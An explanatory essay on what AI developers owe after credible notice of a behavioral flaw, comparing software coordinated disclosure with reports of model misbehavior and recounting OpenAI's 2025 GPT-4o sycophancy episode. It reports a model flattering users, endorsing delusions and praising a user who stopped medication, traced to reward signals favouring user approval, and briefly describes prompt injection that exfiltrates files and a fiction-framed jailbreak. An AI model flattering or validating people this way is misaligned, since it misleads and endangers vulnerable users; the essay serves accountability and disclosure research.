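# Developer obligations after credible notice of a behavioral flaw in a model

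## How software vulnerabilities are disclosed, and what a behavioral flaw is

A behavioral flaw in an AI model is a tendency to act in ways that harm users or depart from the developer's stated intentions, in ordinary use and without an attacker. One example is sycophancy, in which the model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Another is manipulation, in which the model influences a person's beliefs or choices by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. Developers cannot find every flaw themselves, because people use general-purpose models in ways that nobody considered during development, as Longpre, Zhu and colleagues point out in *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of the forms through which people report problems with AI systems. Users, relatives or researchers later report some of the flaws that developers miss. A report is credible notice if it contains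 enough evidence that a reasonable developer would investigate it, and it raises the question of what the developer then owes to the sender, to users and to the authorities.

AI developers have no common procedure for handling reports of behavioral flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the handling of reported harms as largely ad hoc. It contrasts this with software security, where researchers and companies have spent some thirty years working out a routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder of a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. US civilian agencies must now adopt disclosure policies, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act obliges software manufacturers to set up a disclosure process. Much of the argument about behavioral flaws concerns whether coordinated disclosure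 would work for them.

### From discovery to publication

A software vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, perhaps to read private data, take control of a computer or cause physical damage. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) is the most widely used account of how vulnerabilities are disclosed. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has relayed reports between researchers and software companies since 1988. The guide reduces the process to two questions that everyone who learns of a vulnerability keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know? The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". The current web edition, CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, divides the process into six phases: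 discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

Almost anyone can discover a software vulnerability. The finder is often a professional researcher, but Householder and colleagues also mention a five-year-old in San Diego who got into his father's Xbox Live account without the password by holding down the space bar. People who deliberately look for vulnerabilities should test on equipment they have permission to use, away from real users and their data.

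The finder then writes privately to the vendor, the company or person responsible for updating the product. A useful report gives the exact version, what the finder was doing when the problem appeared, steps to reproduce it, and what an attacker could gain. The vendor needs an address that anyone can write to. Householder and colleagues advise against a general contact form that goes through customer support, because many finders balk at having to get past nontechnical staff.

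Next the vendor acknowledges the report, commonly within 24 to 48 hours. A finder who hears nothing may take the matter to someone else or publish without warning. In a survey by a working group convened by the US Department of Commerce, 70% of security researchers expected regular communication from the vendor about their report, and those who gave up on the process often blamed unmet expectations.

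The next step is triage, which means sorting incoming reports by validity, severity and who should handle them. An analyst first tries to reproduce the problem to confirm that it is real. If it is, the analyst ranks it against the engineers' other pending work, often using a severity score from 1 to 10. Householder and colleagues warn against using such a score as a rigid cutoff. They think a vendor can reasonably reject a report if it summarizes its analysis for the reporter and allows an appeal.

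To fix a vulnerability, engineers isolate the faulty code, change it and test the result. They also have to look for other ways to reach the same fault, because the report often describes only one. If a fix will take a long time, the vendor can publish interim advice, such as how to switch off the affected feature. The finder, who knows the problem best, checks that the repair works.

Both sides then publish their accounts, usually at nearly the same time and after exchanging drafts to correct errors and agree on who gets credit. In ordinary software, publication comes before deployment, the last phase, because customers have to install the patch and are far less likely to do so if the vendor doesn't say what it fixes. When a service runs on the vendor's own machines, the vendor can sometimes repair every affected system within minutes, and Householder and colleagues note that such repairs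 often never lead to a public notice. Most people use AI models this way, through a website or app that the developer controls.

A third party, called a coordinator, can join when the finder and vendor need help. Coordinators include CERT/CC, national computer-security teams, and commercial bug bounty companies. They can guide a finder who may be inexperienced, or notify vendors when a flaw in a shared component may affect dozens of them. They also mediate when the finder and vendor disagree about whether the behavior is reproducible, whether it affects security, or when to publish.

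The obligations on each side are customs, and Householder and colleagues state outright that their guide is not a standard. Still, the customs are fairly definite:

- The finder owes the vendor careful testing, a private and detailed report, and patience while the vendor makes progress in good faith.
- The vendor owes the finder a working address, a prompt reply, an honest assessment, regular news and credit, and it owes its customers a repair and an explanation.
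- The coordinator owes both sides neutrality, and owes every affected vendor timely word of the problem.

Many vendors add a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over good-faith research. In the Commerce Department survey, 60% of researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor, and only 15% expected payment. Vendors pay researchers through bug bounties, programs that reward outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope.

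### The bargain and its origin

The routine is a trade between the finder and the vendor. The finder accepts an embargo, a period in which the flaw stays out of public view, and gives up the attention that immediate publication would bring. The vendor spends that time on a repair that it might otherwise have put off. To protect the finder, the embargo has a deadline, after which the finder may publish whether or not the vendor has finished. Householder and colleagues put the usual period at 45 to 90 days in 2017. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known figure, but Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a new policy because attackers using AI now move too fast for a 90-day embargo. The finder has grounds to publish early if there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, or if the vendor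 refuses to admit that it exists, and the vendor has grounds for a delay if it is making steady progress on a difficult repair.

Current disclosure practice grew out of a dispute between software vendors and the researchers who found flaws in their products. In the early years of computer networks, researchers reported flaws privately to vendors and told nobody else. An article from 2001 on the Information Security News mailing list recounts how CERT/CC, founded in 1988, became a clearing house that verified reports, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix was available. Under that rule, a vendor could avoid publication by never producing a fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in a January 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"*, recalls that vendors ignored private reports and sometimes threatened the researchers who sent them. When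 researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, vendors called it theoretical. Researchers then began to publish everything, a practice known as full disclosure, and vendors began to patch. Schneier's explanation is economic, in that a vulnerability hurts users much more than the company that sold the software until publicity makes it the company's problem too.

Vendors saw mainly the damage that disclosure caused. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), then head of Microsoft's security response center, blamed published attack instructions for a year of destructive computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda. Some of the worms reused the published code down to the file names. Culp wanted researchers to work with the vendor until a patch was ready, and then to describe the danger without explaining how to exploit the vulnerability. But by his own account,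 patches had been available for as much as a year before the worms spread, so the episode is better evidence against publishing attack instructions than against disclosing a vulnerability before a fix exists.

Coordinated disclosure gives vendors the head start Culp wanted, backed by the threat of publication Schneier insisted on. Schneier accepted the arrangement as "a good idea", but only as long as full disclosure remained the alternative. Some evidence beyond the participants' recollections suggests that this threat motivates vendors. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 statistical analysis by Arora and colleagues as showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of patches.

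### Flaw, hazard and incident

People who report problems with AI systems come from security, safety engineering and other backgrounds, and they use the same words differently. Longpre and colleagues, who compared twelve reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, offer a set of definitions. Their broadest term, "flaw", covers any conditions or behaviors through which an AI system can violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of its use. The wording closely follows the CERT guide's definition of a vulnerability, but that definition covers only violations of a security policy. A flaw need not involve malice or have already hurt anyone.

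An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability" in exactly the same words as "hazard", and the difference they give is that safety engineers use "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability". Early in their reporting form, the reporter answers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and the answers determine which further questions appear. In practice, then, the possibility of an attacker distinguishes a vulnerability from other hazards, which matches the usual sense of "vulnerability" in software security.

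Suppose a model tends to endorse whatever a user says about their own health. This tendency is a flaw, and because it could lead to harm, it is also a hazard from the day the developer releases the model. If a user stops taking a necessary medicine after the model praises the decision, that is an incident. One flaw can produce thousands of incidents or none. A relative who gives the developer notice of an incident by sending a saved conversation has shown that something happened once, but establishing the flaw behind it takes further work.

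Cattell and colleagues define a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope that the designers set for the model. This gives a reviewer something definite to check against, but the result depends heavily on what the developer wrote down. A company that never said its model should disagree with a mistaken user could deny that constant agreement was a flaw. The definition of a behavioral flaw avoids this problem by counting harm to users as well as departures from stated intentions, though it leads to arguments about what counts as harm.

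### Where a behavioral flaw differs from a vulnerability

Problems with AI models range from traditional software vulnerabilities to behavioral flaws. At one end, an AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as email, reads a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions. The agent follows them and sends the user's private files to the attacker. This is a vulnerability in the full traditional sense, even though the weakness lies partly in a model. At the other end, a user tells a chatbot he suspects his colleagues are spying on him. The chatbot calls the suspicion reasonable, and when he returns with more signs, it calls those convincing too. This is a validation spiral, a conversation in which a model's agreement strengthens a false or harmful belief, which then draws more agreement. The tendency behind it is a behavioral flaw. Between these two cases is the jailbreak, an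 input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as a request for weapon-making instructions presented as a scene in a novel.

| | Data leak through a hijacked agent | Jailbreak | Validation spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider | Usually the user | None |
| Present or absent, or a matter of frequency | The opening is present or absent; attacks through it may fail | Frequency, though one success can be serious | Frequency |
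| Discrete patch | Often, in the software around the model | Partial: filters stop known inputs | Rarely |
| Might the "victim" like it? | No | The user wants the output; others bear the risk | Yes |

Householder and colleagues describe coordinated disclosure as a way of reducing an adversary's advantage while the vendor works on a repair. A validation spiral has no adversary. It can happen to someone who has never heard of the flaw, and it will happen no more often if the flaw becomes public, which is one reason people dispute whether an embargo makes sense for such flaws. Some flaws that do harm without an attacker can also be exploited by one. For example, a swindler could build a product on a model that manipulates people well. In a jailbreak, the customer is the one working against the safeguards, and the people at risk are others.

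A program either contains a given coding error or it does not. Some errors cause trouble only when two operations coincide, but an engineer can still point to the faulty line. Models, as Cattell and colleagues stress, are expected to make mistakes, and they lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. How often a behavior occurs therefore matters when assessing a report. Their example is a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may call for only a routine update, but a simple recipe for getting past the filter deserves attention. They also accept that some behavior is so unacceptable to the developer that a single instance is enough. Most reports fall between these extremes, and someone has to judge each case.

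This complicates triage. If a model feeds a user's delusion in 1% of the conversations where it has the chance, a tester who runs 50 such conversations will see no failure about three times in five (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6), so an honest developer could fail to reproduce a real flaw. Yet a rate far too low for such a test to catch, say one conversation in ten thousand, would still produce a thousand bad conversations a day in a service that handles ten million. Cattell and colleagues foresee that outsiders may assemble damning examples from a system that works as well as anyone could expect, and that developers may dismiss sound reports on statistical grounds that nobody outside can check. The question for a behavioral flaw is therefore how often it happens and what rate is too high, rather than whether the developer can reproduce it. Measuring the rate requires data that the developer usually holds,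 and deciding what rate is too high is not a purely technical matter.

**Patch.** Engineers can block the agent in the data leak from sending files to unfamiliar addresses, even if the agent can still be tricked, and that is a discrete change to ordinary software. A model's tendency to agree with users has no line of code that engineers can fix in the same way. Cattell and colleagues list the alternatives as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Retraining a model to agree less alters the network that also produces its other behavior, so the developer has to check for new faults, such as contradicting users who are right. Remediation is a broader term for anything that reduces the harm from a flaw, including a warning, withdrawal or a return to an earlier version. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made the model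 overly flattering. Unlike most software vendors, developers can change a hosted model for everyone at once. This control also makes it hard for a finder to confirm the repair, because users often cannot tell which version they are using, and nobody outside the developer can run the old version for comparison once the developer has replaced it.

Users may like a behavioral flaw in a way they would never like a security flaw that exposed their files. Many people want a chatbot that tells them they are right, and a person deep in a validation spiral may value the conversation more than any other they have. This weakens three of the assumptions behind coordinated disclosure. First, the person affected is unlikely to be the finder, so the report will tend to come from a relative, a clinician or a researcher who has seen only part of what happened. Second, users who would hurry to install a security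 patch may resent a change that makes the model less agreeable. Third, the incentive problem that Schneier described gets worse. An ordinary vulnerability harms the vendor less than it harms users, but a flattering model may bring the developer more use and higher ratings for as long as it stays unrepaired. Users' enjoyment of the flaw does not justify leaving it in place, because someone can enjoy being believed without choosing to be misled, as with the user who believed the chatbot about his colleagues.

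Proposals for handling reports of behavioral flaws take three positions. The first, held by Cattell and colleagues among others, would adapt coordinated disclosure to cover model behavior. The second reserves bug bounties for traditional security vulnerabilities and sends reports about model behavior through separate channels. The third treats a behavioral flaw as a product-safety defect, like a faulty brake or a contaminated medicine, so the developer has duties to users and regulators whether or not it has an agreement with whoever found the flaw.

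## What OpenAI was told about GPT-4o and what it did

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until August 2025. OpenAI updated it every few months, and by the spring of 2025 it had become so agreeable that it praised foolish ideas and endorsed delusions. No other case shows in such detail what a developer knew about a behavioral flaw and when. OpenAI published two accounts within days of withdrawing one of the updates. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. People who have sued OpenAI make further allegations, which carry less weight than the company's accounts or the Times article.

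Warnings reached OpenAI through user emails, staff objections, public complaints and published research. An email tells the company about one person's experience. Staff can object to a particular version before its release. Public complaints also reach the press and other users. Research usually describes a tendency across many people or models, and seldom shows whether the version now in use has it.

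### Emails and research in March 2025

OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the emails came. In February 2025, members of its Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told The Verge that eliminating it was a priority, according to Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI therefore had good reason to test its own models, but none of this was a report that any version of GPT-4o was sycophantic.

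In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received many puzzling emails. The senders felt that ChatGPT knew them better than any person did and was revealing cosmic secrets. Altman forwarded the emails to several senior colleagues and asked for an inquiry. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar" as behavior the company had not seen before.

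One such email would hardly have been credible notice. The senders were delighted and reported no fault, so a reader could have taken any one of them for a happy customer or for someone already unwell. A run of similar messages in one month is harder to explain if the model played no part. Altman's request is the best evidence that together the emails amounted to credible notice. It is much less clear what the inquiry found. OpenAI did not mention the emails in either of its accounts that spring. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

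OpenAI's own research appeared online the same month. Its safety researchers and a team at MIT wanted to know whether a new, more humanlike voice affected ChatGPT users' well-being. They analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This result does not show whether heavy use harmed people or unhappy people used ChatGPT more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months.

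On March 27, OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that staff called GG. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described it as more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative". Because GG came out so late in March, some of the emails probably concerned an earlier version. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that on March 1 a California man with bipolar disorder told GPT-4o he believed he was Christ but feared he was deluded, and that the model suggested a "divine calling". If the transcript is accurate, the flaw predated the updates that made it notorious. OpenAI's servers held that conversation, though this does not show that anyone there had read it.

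### HH and the objection to it

For the next update, engineers narrowed many slightly different versions of GPT-4o to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of users who received a new version with those of other users. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure for the product team.

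HH still had to go through OpenAI's "vibe check", in which the Model Behavior team talks to a new version and judges how it comes across. According to one member, the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI described the objection more mildly in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025. It wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some had indicated that the model "felt" slightly off. It also said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Slack channel may have been one of those discussions, in which case the two accounts are compatible. Even so, the other account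 suggests that decision-makers heard specialists name the flaw before the release, while OpenAI's suggests that they heard a vague unease.

Either way, the testers' warning was credible notice, and the strongest that OpenAI is known to have had before the release. It came from people whose job was to judge the model's manner, and it concerned a specific version that the company could still hold back. By its own account, OpenAI weighed whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" and decided to launch because the users who had tried it liked it. It rolled out the update on April 24 and 25. A week later it said the decision had been "the wrong call".

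### The weekend decision to return to GG

Users had begun complaining publicly before HH came out. On April 18, one wrote on X that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* linked such complaints, including Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes, to the March 27 update. The complaints were therefore about GG, and OpenAI could reasonably have seen many of them as a matter of taste.

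After HH the examples became more serious. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, describes a screenshot in which the model warmly encouraged a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that when another user said he was going to stop taking his medication, the model replied "I am so proud of you". A single screenshot is weak evidence, because some users were baiting the model into ridiculous answers and a screenshot can leave out earlier messages. But OpenAI could enter the same messages itself, so it needed little from the people complaining beyond the examples.

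By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full return to GG, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had made no visible change in the month after the March emails, but it responded to public ridicule within a weekend. This fits Schneier's argument that publicity turns a problem for users into a problem for the vendor. HH was also easier to deal with, because OpenAI knew which update was responsible and had the previous version ready. The complaints came largely from people who had noticed and disliked the flattery, whereas the senders of the March emails had been won over.

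GG had the flaw too. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* dates the post to that same Sunday, when the last two updates in OpenAI's release notes were HH and GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. A Wall Street Journal report from February 2026, republished by To Vima, also says the model was still sycophantic after the reversal.

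OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced" behavior. That was probably true compared with HH, but OpenAI did not tell them in either of its accounts that GG had the same fault to a lesser degree. From that Sunday on, OpenAI could not plausibly deny having notice of sycophancy in the model that hundreds of millions of people were using. It had much less evidence of what sycophancy could do to someone over weeks of conversation.

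### What OpenAI said had gone wrong

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second explains how that happened. Late in training, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, and the weight given to each shapes how the model behaves. The signals measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

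For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The teams that met on the Monday after the release had found the same cause, too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Someone who hears that it is brave to give up a medicine may press thumbs-up immediately, and is unlikely to go back and change the rating if they fall ill a month later.

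The A/B test could not correct for this, because it also measured what users liked. OpenAI's other behavioral tests "generally looked good", but they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and the release process included no specific test for it. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made that research part of the process. It did test answers about suicide and health, but the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by a malicious user, reflecting the assumption of an attacker that is common in software security. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the behavior was contrary to the company's stated intentions and was a flaw even under the narrow definition that Cattell and colleagues use.

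In the first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to steer training and system prompts away from sycophancy, and to let more users test models before release. It also promised users more control over the model's personality. The second account went further:

- OpenAI would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
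- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and give hands-on testing more weight.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The programmer Simon Willison found the first account "relatively thin". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. By the standards of coordinated disclosure, the second account is a candid example of the explanation a vendor owes its customers. But OpenAI promised much less to people who report problems. Neither account gave an address for reports of harm or promised to reply to them.

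### From June to October 2025

After the April update, people at OpenAI began to connect the MIT study with the reports of troubling conversations they were seeing online and in emails. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave a talk to colleagues about making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Afterward, some employees told him about difficult experiences their relatives and friends had had. Their accounts were much like those in users' emails, but Heidecke could question the colleagues who gave them.

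Reporting on "spirals of delusion" went from a trickle to a flood that summer, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). The articles described what had happened to particular people, so OpenAI now had public notice of injury as well as of an irritating tone. The Times eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. According to Landymore, OpenAI answered press questions with the same prepared response for more than a month.

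OpenAI changed its public position on August 4, admitting in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called such cases rare. The same day, it introduced the break reminders that its safety researchers had suggested after the MIT study.

Later that month, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o at the same time, but many users objected so strongly that it quickly restored the model for paying subscribers.

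In a further update on October 3, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to recognize when users are in distress and calm the conversation down. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the results.

| Subject of the conversation | Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Share of responses meeting OpenAI's criteria in an automated test: August GPT-5, then October GPT-5 |
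|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

These are OpenAI's own tests and criteria, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The company picked conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. The 27% figure is for the August version of GPT-5, but in the Lines complaint Tech Justice Law mistakenly infers from it that GPT-4o answered badly in about 73% of critical mental health conversations. The figure does suggest that OpenAI released GPT-5 before it had a demanding test of how a model responds to delusions. The company did not announce until October that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests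 for new models.

OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI was still targeting frequency of return, one of the measures that had favored HH.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

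In a public question-and-answer session in late October, Altman called GPT-4o "a model that was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He also said some users loved it, and promised that paying adults could keep it for now. By then OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which should have reduced the danger. The rerouting may also explain why ChatGPT refused to impersonate a divine being for Lines in an October 30 exchange that Tech Justice Law cites. His lawyers argue that the refusal proves OpenAI could have prevented his delusions all along. But the safer responses came after months of work with clinicians, so they are poor evidence of what the company could have done in March.

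OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Its stated reasons were that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The announcement did not mention harm. To Vima reports that people briefed on the decision gave the Wall Street Journal a further reason: officials said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that outside developers could still build products on the model.

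Many users were distressed. One man in Arizona said GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, several of which asked OpenAI to keep the model. The Human Line Project, a support group, had by then collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion and said most involved GPT-4o.

### The case for OpenAI

The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did in March and April 2025, when they were scattered. Executives had the emails, the safety researchers had the MIT study, Model Behavior had doubts about HH, and the complaints about GG were on Reddit and X among many other posts about ChatGPT. None of these connected flattery to psychosis. The scattered evidence is a fair defense of OpenAI's decision to release HH, but a weaker defense of what followed. Altman had personally seen the emails and publicly acknowledged the sycophancy by April 27. OpenAI could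 also have appointed someone to bring the reports together, which is the purpose of triage.

OpenAI also could not tell how common the problem was. It had 500 million weekly users and was not looking for distress in their conversations, so a handful of emails could have reflected either a serious flaw or the number of people who would ordinarily be in crisis among that many users. The company could act quickly on problems it did monitor. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, in less than a week because automated tools had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI has since built much broader monitoring, and describes using AI reviewers to look for misbehavior across millions of conversations. The lack of data excuses some delay in learning the scale of the harm. But the March emails were themselves a reason to start looking, since a developer that does not look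 can remain uncertain indefinitely.

Users preferred HH in the trial and came back to it more often, and in August they demanded GPT-4o back. A company needs a good reason to override such preferences, and some people clearly valued the model for more than flattery. But users' preference for HH was weak evidence that it was safe, because the flaw in question was that it pleased users too much. OpenAI conceded most of this in May 2025, when it wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility".

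Finally, a full repair was difficult. According to *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), experts said there was no easy fix for sycophancy, and other companies' chatbots have the problem too. But OpenAI could have partly addressed it by going back to a version older than GG or by warning users that GG was also too agreeable. Going back would have sacrificed some ability in math and coding and might not have helped people like Lines, whose conversations began earlier, while a warning would have had little downside.

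Much of what outsiders know about the decisions of March and April still rests on employees' recollections, many of them anonymous. OpenAI's internal documents may confirm or correct some of these accounts. In June 2026, attorneys general from 42 states subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Florida had sued OpenAI, alleging that it ignored internal and external safety warnings.

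## The case for extending coordinated disclosure to model behavior

Cattell and colleagues make the fullest case for extending coordinated disclosure to model behavior. They would keep the private report, the time to respond and the eventual publication, but change what counts as reportable. Software security applies the same test to every product. An entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog managed by the nonprofit MITRE, requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that flatters a patient into giving up a medicine has no such weakness. Cattell and colleagues would instead compare each model with its developer's own account of what the model is for. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside that stated intent and scope, so the same answer can be a flaw in one model and acceptable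 in another.

Advocates also have a point about fairness. When the New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 over the use of its articles, it had the money to document its claims and the readership to publicize them. Most people harmed by a model have neither. A formal procedure would give them a hearing even if they had no lawyer or large following.

### How coordinated flaw disclosure would work

The developer first publishes an extended model card, a document describing the model and its intended uses. Under "intent", the developer states the system's purpose and, where possible, measures of success. One sample statement is that a malware detector wrongly flags no more than one harmless file in a thousand. Under "scope", the developer lists known problems that it cannot or will not fix within the next year, so that nobody spends time reporting them. The card covers the whole product, including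 any filters around the model. A developer that promises to block hate speech is therefore responsible for any that gets past the filter, even if everyone knows that the underlying model can produce it.

Anyone who sees a violation can then submit sample inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card. A single sample is enough. The developer checks whether the samples show what the reporter claims, and then whether the behavior is within the scope and contrary to the intent. It can also reject a report if the reporter picked the samples in a way that exaggerates the problem.

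After any rejection, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine confidential data that the developer won't show the reporter, and it can recognize the flaw over the developer's objection, which obliges the developer to start fixing it. Cattell and colleagues borrow the idea from appeals procedures in the CVE program and at bug bounty companies, but they admit that their panel would take much more authority away from the vendor. They justify this because the developer of a hosted model is often the only party able to verify a report. They expect the two sides to settle the vast majority of cases without the panel.

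Recognized flaws go into a public record modeled on CVE. The developer also keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has published a rule that its model should not encourage anyone to stop a prescribed medicine without consulting a doctor. A tester poses as a user who takes lithium for bipolar disorder, feels well and plans to quit. The model praises the plan in 14 of 200 such conversations (7%). The tester sends the developer all 200, including the 186 in which the model behaved properly, and quotes the rule.

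The developer reruns the tester's opening messages and gets a similar failure rate, so the report passes the initial check. It is also clearly within the rules. The most likely dispute is over how often the model fails in real use. The developer replies that the tester's imaginary patient was unusually cheerful and insistent, and that the model fails in only two of every thousand real conversations about stopping medicine. The tester cannot check this.

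On appeal, the panel can ask for the data behind the developer's figure. If the figure is sound, the panel still has to decide whether two failures in a thousand violate a rule that doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Cattell and colleagues note that on a strict reading any error would be a violation, but they would let a panel disregard an error that falls within industry standards. Since stopping lithium abruptly can be dangerous, a panel could reasonably decide that even one failure is too many.

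If the panel upholds the report, the developer has to choose a remedy, and it gains a test that it can run on every later version. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process in April 2025, and one accepted report of this kind would have given it the start of one. However, a developer can train its model to handle a fixed set of messages and leave the general tendency in place. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, may withhold some of its test inputs so that it can check later whether a developer has really fixed the problem.

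Cattell and colleagues arranged a trial of their procedure at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference. Participants received detailed model cards and prepared statistically valid reports, and an independent panel mediated disputes. Longpre and colleagues regard the trial as proof that outsiders can conduct structured evaluations at scale. It is weaker evidence that a developer would accept a ruling against a product with hundreds of millions of users.

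### What FLARE-AI adds

In Cattell and colleagues' scheme, each report goes to one developer. The website FLARE-AI lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system to several organizations at once. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a demonstration version of the site on July 1, 2026. Ghosh is also one of the three people who proposed coordinated flaw disclosure.

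The site accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents alike, so the reporter doesn't need to know which of these terms applies. Nor does the reporter have to find a published rule that the model broke, since Longpre and colleagues count violations of implicit policies as flaws. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
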